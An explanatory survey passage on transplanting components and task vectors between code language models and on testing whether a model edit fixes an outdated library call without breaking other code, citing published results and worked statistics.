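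A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so their sizes match and the directions may still have similar meanings. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-7B and models fine-tuned from it. The models read what was in each of seven boxes, in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and then had to name the object in one box. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

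The researchers ran Llama and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. When they copied the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name, Llama became as accurate as the fine-tuned model. This is limited evidence that the models are compatible, because those heads act last and their outputs already reflect the fine-tuned model's earlier computation. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position was a better test, because Llama's own later heads had to use the copied signal. This also raised accuracy substantially, so the two models' directions seem to be compatible.

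The experiment moved activations, not weights, so both Llama and the fine-tuned model had to process every prompt. A head moved permanently into Llama would receive Llama's own, weaker signals. It might also depend on other heads from the fine-tuned model. Prakash and colleagues traced the behaviour to 72 heads in Llama but to 175 in each of the arithmetic models.

### Adding and subtracting weight differences

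A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. If two models share an ancestor, replacing one component of the base model is the same as adding the part of the task vector that belongs to that component:

W_base + (W_tuned − W_base) = W_tuned

Task vectors are more flexible than replacement because researchers can also scale, combine or subtract them. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tuned each of six code models twice, once to prefer secure programs and once to prefer vulnerable ones. Their method, SecVecCoder, then computes

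W_new = W_base + (W_secure − W_base) − 1.5 × (W_vulnerable − W_base)

Here is a toy example with two weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After training on secure code | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| After training on vulnerable code | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Secure task vector | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Vulnerable task vector | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| New model | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Both kinds of training raised weight 1, perhaps because both taught the model the format of the examples. The subtraction more than cancels this change. The two kinds of training moved weight 2 in opposite directions, so the two vectors reinforce each other when one is subtracted.

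The method should therefore work best when the two vectors point in different directions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced quite similar vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.77. Wang and colleagues instead used a training method that concentrates on the tokens where the secure and vulnerable programs differ, which lowered the similarities to between −0.73 and 0.03.

They tested the models on 17 programming tasks, with 100 answers to each. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the tests and had no flaw that CodeQL detected:

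| Model | Unchanged | Secure vector added | Vulnerable vector subtracted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5 | 70.1 | 77.4 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2 | 65.2 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |

Adding the secure vector alone gives the ordinary fine-tuned model, so the subtraction improved on fine-tuning in every case. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose the formula and the strength of 1.5 using the same 17 tasks. On 12 other tasks, which involved kinds of flaw absent from the training data, the average rose from 51.6% to 70.7%, although StarCoder2-7B gained only 2 points. The new models take no longer to generate code.

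SecVecCoder is strong evidence that weight differences can be usefully combined in code models with a common ancestor. But it changes weights throughout the model, so it does not show that any single part could be swapped. Thang and colleagues' training of selected neurons suggests that a small part of the combined vector might be enough. Applying the vector to one layer at a time would test this.

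### Models of different sizes

Models of different sizes usually have no common ancestor, even when they belong to the same family. *Neural Incompatibility* (2025) argues that transferring knowledge between such models by moving parameters is fundamentally difficult because the models differ in behaviour and parameter structure.

*Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses activations instead. Its method, SemAlign, relies on the two models sharing a vocabulary. It calculates token vectors from each model's output matrix, as MINT does. It then measures how strongly an activation in the larger model points towards each token's vector, and combines the smaller model's token vectors in the same proportions. This produces a translated activation of the right length for the smaller model.

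SemAlign pairs each layer of the smaller model with one from the larger model. It then trains the smaller model's layers one at a time, using the translated activations and the larger model's output probabilities as targets. This is a form of retraining, because no part moves between the models.

The researchers compared SemAlign with two earlier methods that do inject parameters from the larger model. LaTen aligns the parameters before injecting them, while Seeking fine-tunes the smaller model afterwards. The smaller model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 14.1% on HumanEval without any transfer:

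| Larger model | Its own score | LaTen | Seeking | SemAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 18.8% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 47.6% | 14.0% | 16.1% | 20.1% |
| WizardCoder-13B-Python | 56.7% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 19.5% |

LaTen, the closest of the three to a transplant, transferred almost no coding ability. SemAlign did better but closed only 18% of the gap to CodeLlama and 13% of the gap to WizardCoder. Each result comes from a single run. The main comparison also leaves out a model trained only on the larger model's output probabilities, so it does not show how much the translated activations contributed.

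Gu and colleagues also found that corresponding layers of the two Llama chat models had similar activations even before the transfer. They take this as a sign that activations are more compatible than weights. But their similarity measure is unaffected by rotations, so two models could score highly even if a neuron copied from one to the other would write in the wrong direction.

### Networks made of replaceable modules

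Software engineering researchers have successfully replaced parts of image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, split small networks that recognise handwritten characters and clothing into one module per class. The modules run side by side on the same image and the answer is the class with the highest score, so the modules' internal vectors never have to match.

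In one test, a network was trained on 6,000 examples of every digit except 5, for which it had only 500. Replacing its module for 5 with one from another network raised its overall accuracy from 96.8% to 98.7%. In 40 swaps between networks without such an obvious weakness, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points on average and rose in only 10.

In *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, Qi, Gao and colleagues (2022) improved larger image classifiers in a similar way. They took the score for one class from a module of a stronger model and kept the weak model's scores for the other classes. Precision for that class rose by 12.5% on average and recall by 2.1%. A follow-up, *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023), points out that separately trained models can produce scores on different scales.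 If a weak model's scores lie between 0 and 10 and those of an imported "dog" module lie between 20 and 40, the combined model will label every picture a dog.

Later methods train a network to be modular from the start. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) reward an image classifier for using the same few neurons for every picture in a class and different neurons for different classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, each module in one network needed 2.7% of the weights. Models assembled from the modules were 94.5% accurate, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network. The modules still shared almost all their weights in the first three layers, which detect simple features such as edges.

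To replace a module, Ngo and colleagues add a small layer that learns to put the scores on the same scale. This improved accuracy on the replaced class by an average of 12.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (the figure in their published summary), but by only 3.0 points on pictures of house numbers. Some of the gain may come from training the extra layer rather than from the replacement, because accuracy on the other nine classes also rose, by an average of 6.8 points, when the weak CIFAR-10 model was undertrained.

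*NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of training to transformers. Across two transformers and four convolutional networks, its modules were 58% smaller than those from the previous best method and slightly more accurate. These transformers were also classifiers, so the results don't show that the method would work on a model that writes code. Unlike a classifier, a code model has no list of classes that defines what each module should do, and correcting one outdated call can involve many different tokens.

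*EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts language model that was not built specifically for code. Each feed-forward block in such a model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few process each token. EMO's training encourages the tokens in a document to share a pool of experts. When the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to one subject, EMO kept its performance, while ordinary mixture-of-experts models broke down. An ordinary model also showed signs of modularity after further training with EMO's objective, so it may be possible to make existing models more modular. But using some of a model's experts on their own is easier than moving them into another model.

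### What a transplant between code models would have to show

The easiest pair to start with would be a base code model and a version of it fine-tuned on newer library code. Suppose the base model still passes `loop` to `wait_for` and the fine-tuned one does not. A researcher could copy the weights of one head, neuron or layer from the fine-tuned model into the base model, without further training, and check whether it still passes `loop` when writing new programs that need `wait_for`. Copying every part would produce the fine-tuned model, so the useful finding would be how small a part is enough to correct the call.

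The experiment would also need to rule out simpler explanations. Copying a different part of the same size would show whether the choice of part matters. Ablating the original part would show whether the new one contributes anything, since Katzy and colleagues found that removing heads alone can correct some completions. The researcher could also put the old part into the fine-tuned model, which should bring the outdated call back if the part is responsible for the difference.

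Separately trained models would also need a translation between their activations. The researcher should fit it on text unrelated to `wait_for`, or the translation itself could learn the correction. As a check, the researcher could transplant the corresponding part from a third model that also makes the mistake, using a translation fitted in the same way. If the outdated call still disappeared, the correction could not have come from the transplanted part.

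## How do you test that an edit fixed the fault and broke nothing else?

A transplanted head or an edited neuron may stop a model from passing `loop` to `wait_for`, but it may also change code that has nothing to do with `wait_for`. No single test detects both effects. A maintainer needs a series of tests that starts with the fault and moves outwards, and should run each one on both the original and the edited model:

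| Test | Example | What failure looks like | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault itself | The prompt that produced `loop` | `loop` is still there, or the call is right but the rest is nonsense | Pass@1 on whole programs |
| Reworded task | The same request in other words | The old call returns | Pass@1 on the new wordings |
| Nearby behaviour that should change | A different program that needs `wait_for` | The old call returns, or the program avoids `wait_for` | Share of programs that pass and use the new form |
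| Unrelated coding tasks | Programs that use other functions | Wrong functions, syntax errors or repetition | Number of tasks that passed before and now fail |
| Non-coding ability | Summaries, arithmetic, questions | Wrong or garbled answers | Scores on language benchmarks |

These tests don't show whether the edited component was the right one to choose, which takes random-set controls and a range of budgets.

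### From one prompt to other programs

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, ran the first four tests on outdated Python library calls, such as `torch.svd`, which `torch.linalg.svd` has replaced. They took real functions from GitHub and kept only the prompts for which the model chose the outdated call three times out of three. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote the expected function, in percent:

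| Method | The fault | Reworded code | Other code that needs the function | Unrelated functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 85.2 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| A-GRACE | 96.2 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 97.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |

AdaLoRA is a form of LoRA that makes larger updates in the more important layers. Lin and colleagues introduced AdaLoRA-L, which does not update the layers that matter for every function. GRACE would look almost perfect if tested only on the fault and unrelated code, but it had memorised one prompt. A-GRACE still worked when the prompt was reworded, but it failed on about half of the other programs.

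These scores count a line as correct if it contains the right function, even with the wrong arguments. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) instead ran the models' programs in a version of Python with invented changes to 140 functions, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple`.

Passing the tests still didn't prove that a model had learned the change, because it could avoid the function. On problems that the unedited CodeLlama had solved with the function, the model edited with GRACE passed 41% in five attempts, but it used the changed function correctly in only 13%. The other 28% were workarounds, which may be good enough for the programmer who asked for the code. On ten problems that allowed no workaround, no editing method enabled any of the three models to solve more than two.

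### Letting the model finish its answer

Teacher forcing makes an edit look more successful than it is, because it hides the errors that follow a wrong token. Under realistic conditions, Yang and colleagues found an average success rate of 38.5% for factual edits across six methods in Llama-2-7b-chat. The rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for fine-tuning, with ROME at 58.5%.

They also made the test more realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, and every test except the last cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one:

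| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as the edit, with teacher forcing | 100% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 41.2% |
| Model writes its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 3.6% |
| A second model judges the answer as a whole | 75.1% | 78.3% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 0.0% |

Letting the model decide when to stop lowered ROME's score by 22.7 points, almost three times the drop from removing teacher forcing. One edited model gave the correct answer "April 1st" and then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". A code model that closes `wait_for` correctly and then keeps writing brackets would fail in the same way. Lin and colleagues' test would miss this failure if the extra text came on a later line. The safest check is to let the model write until it stops by itself, then run the whole program.

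### Unrelated code

Many researchers check for side effects by running HumanEval before and after an edit. Lin and colleagues argue that this is too indirect, and their results support this. After editing with AdaLoRA-L, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 46.3% on HumanEval, one problem below the original 46.9%, but the share of unrelated functions that stayed the same fell from 99.3% to 88.1%. HumanEval did detect the greater damage from AdaLoRA, which lowered the score to 36.6%.

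A model's output can change between runs even without an edit, and running the original model twice shows how much change to expect by chance. The unedited DeepSeek-Coder reproduced its own earlier choice of function 86.4% of the time. After editing with GRACE, the figure was 86.3%, so GRACE did no detectable harm on this measure.

The same problem may affect Chhetri and colleagues' results. Their unedited models score 100% on every set of problems except the ten without workarounds, presumably because the researchers kept only problems that the models had already solved. The models would probably fail some of those problems on a second run, even without an edit.

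Their study also separates programs that don't compile from those that compile but do the wrong thing. If C is the share of problems with at least one program that compiles, and Q is the share of those that the model solves, the share solved is P = C × Q. When MEMIT edited CodeLlama, C fell from 1 to 0.66 on unrelated problems and P fell from 1 to 0.37, so Q fell from 1 to 0.56. Each factor's share of the loss is its own fall times the average of the other factor:

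- compilation: 0.34 × (1 + 0.56)/2 ≈ 0.26
- behaviour: 0.44 × (1 + 0.66)/2 ≈ 0.37

More than half of the damage was therefore in programs that still compiled, which a syntax check would not have caught.

### Non-coding ability

A code model has to understand requests in ordinary language, so damage to its abilities outside code matters too. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024; not the team behind STAR and ASTRA) tested early editing methods on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarising and judging sentiment. In LLaMA-1 7B, a single edit with the KN method cut performance on all eight tasks to almost zero, although it changed less than 1% of the parameters. With ROME, performance fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated.

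They attribute the damage to the growing change in the weights. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits, 73% had. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. This kept over 94% of the editing success and protected most general abilities better than editing without RECT, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. They did not test RECT with larger numbers of edits.

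Later methods limit the damage in other ways. AlphaEdit protects a chosen set of keys, GRACE leaves the weights unchanged, and AdaLoRA-L avoids widely used layers. These methods don't always limit damage better than older ones. In Lin and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-Coder, AlphaEdit preserved 85.2% of the unrelated functions, while the older MEMIT preserved 91.4% and was about as successful at correcting the fault.

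There is less evidence on how edits affect a code model's general language ability. Li and colleagues measured fluency with an entropy score that falls when a model repeats itself. Editing CodeQwen1.5 with ROME lowered the score from 499 to 392, so repetition is a useful warning sign of damage.

### Tens or hundreds of edits

An edit that passes every test may stop working after the next edit. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to factual answers one after another, the success rate averaged about 9% across methods. Fine-tuning did best at 40.5%, and the other methods averaged less than 3%. But fine-tuning destroyed most of the models' unrelated answers, while GRACE preserved them all and corrected about 2% of the errors. ROME corrected almost none of the errors, even in a version that fixes an inconsistency in the original code.

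In a smaller test, they used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches each time. The first batch worked well initially but deteriorated sharply as they added more, and the later batches were less successful from the start. MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, while fine-tuning did best with one edit at a time.

Chhetri and colleagues have measured this on code models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in five attempts, averaged over three models:

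| Method | Changed functions: one edit | Changed functions: many edits | Unrelated functions: one edit | Unrelated functions: many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 66 | 55 | 89 | 89 |
| A-GRACE | 64 | 22 | 89 | 32 |
| Fine-tuning | 66 | 32 | 87 | 36 |
| ROME | 39 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 36 | 0 | 49 | 0 |

The study tested GRACE with 30, 90 and 270 edits, but its main results give one figure per method, so they don't show when each collapse began. Averages also hide differences between models. After editing with A-GRACE, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder collapsed, but CodeQwen1.5 still solved 95% of the unrelated problems. Another method made CodeQwen1.5 write `defdefdef` repeatedly. Python accepts this as a variable name, so 100% of the model's outputs compiled, but none passed the tests.

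GRACE's stability may be less impressive than it looks, because the method rarely applies a stored correction to a new prompt. Its 66% after one edit could be close to an unedited model's score with the changed functions. Running the unedited models against those functions would show whether it is.

Corrections can interfere with each other even within one line of code. In a Bash example from Gu and colleagues' STAR experiments, correcting the wrong tokens one after another turned the option name `nodes` into `job`. After each new edit, a maintainer should therefore rerun the tests for all earlier edits along with the test for the new one. With one test per edit, 100 edits would need 5,050 test runs.

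### Twelve tasks fixed, five broken

Suppose a maintainer runs 100 tasks before and after an edit, and the original model solves 60 of them:

| | Edited model passes | Edited model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original model passes | 55 | 5 |
| Original model fails | 12 | 28 |

The score rises from 60 to 67, a net gain of 7 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, asks whether the edit fixed more tasks than chance would explain. It ignores the 83 tasks whose result didn't change. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, each of the other 17 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 is

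p = 2 × [C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

Here C(17,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 tasks from 17, and the factor of 2 covers a split in either direction. A gain of 7 points is therefore weak evidence that the edit helps overall. With five breakages, p would fall below 0.05 only with at least 15 fixes.

An edit that fixed seven tasks and broke none would have the same net gain, but p would be 0.016. In the first case, the edit broke 5 of the 60 tasks the model used to get right (8%), and those five could include something important, such as a security check. Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on how often the model was right before the edit, as in the break-even calculation for steering.

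An edit can do harm even when the p-value is high. If it fixed 20 tasks and broke 20, p would be 1, although 40 results had changed. An edit that breaks none of 60 working tasks in a test could still have a true breakage rate of almost 5% (95% confidence).

### What to record

Another maintainer should be able to check the edit and remove it without the help of the person who made it. The record should include:

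- the exact versions of the model and of the library that the edit concerns
- the editing method, its settings and the examples it used
- the location and original value of every changed weight
- the test prompts, generation settings and full outputs from both models
- every task that the edit fixed or broke, and the reason for accepting each breakage
- the edit's place in the sequence of edits, and when to remove it, for example after the next change to the library

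The original values matter because subtracting an edit may not restore them. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. In one common format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.0 rounds back to 1.0, and subtracting 0.003 then gives about 0.996.

The order of edits matters because most methods calculate each edit from the weights that earlier edits left behind. Removing the third of ten edits leaves seven later edits that were calculated with the third in place. It is safer to restore the weights from before the third edit, then recalculate and retest the later ones. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged, so a maintainer can delete the stored correction instead.
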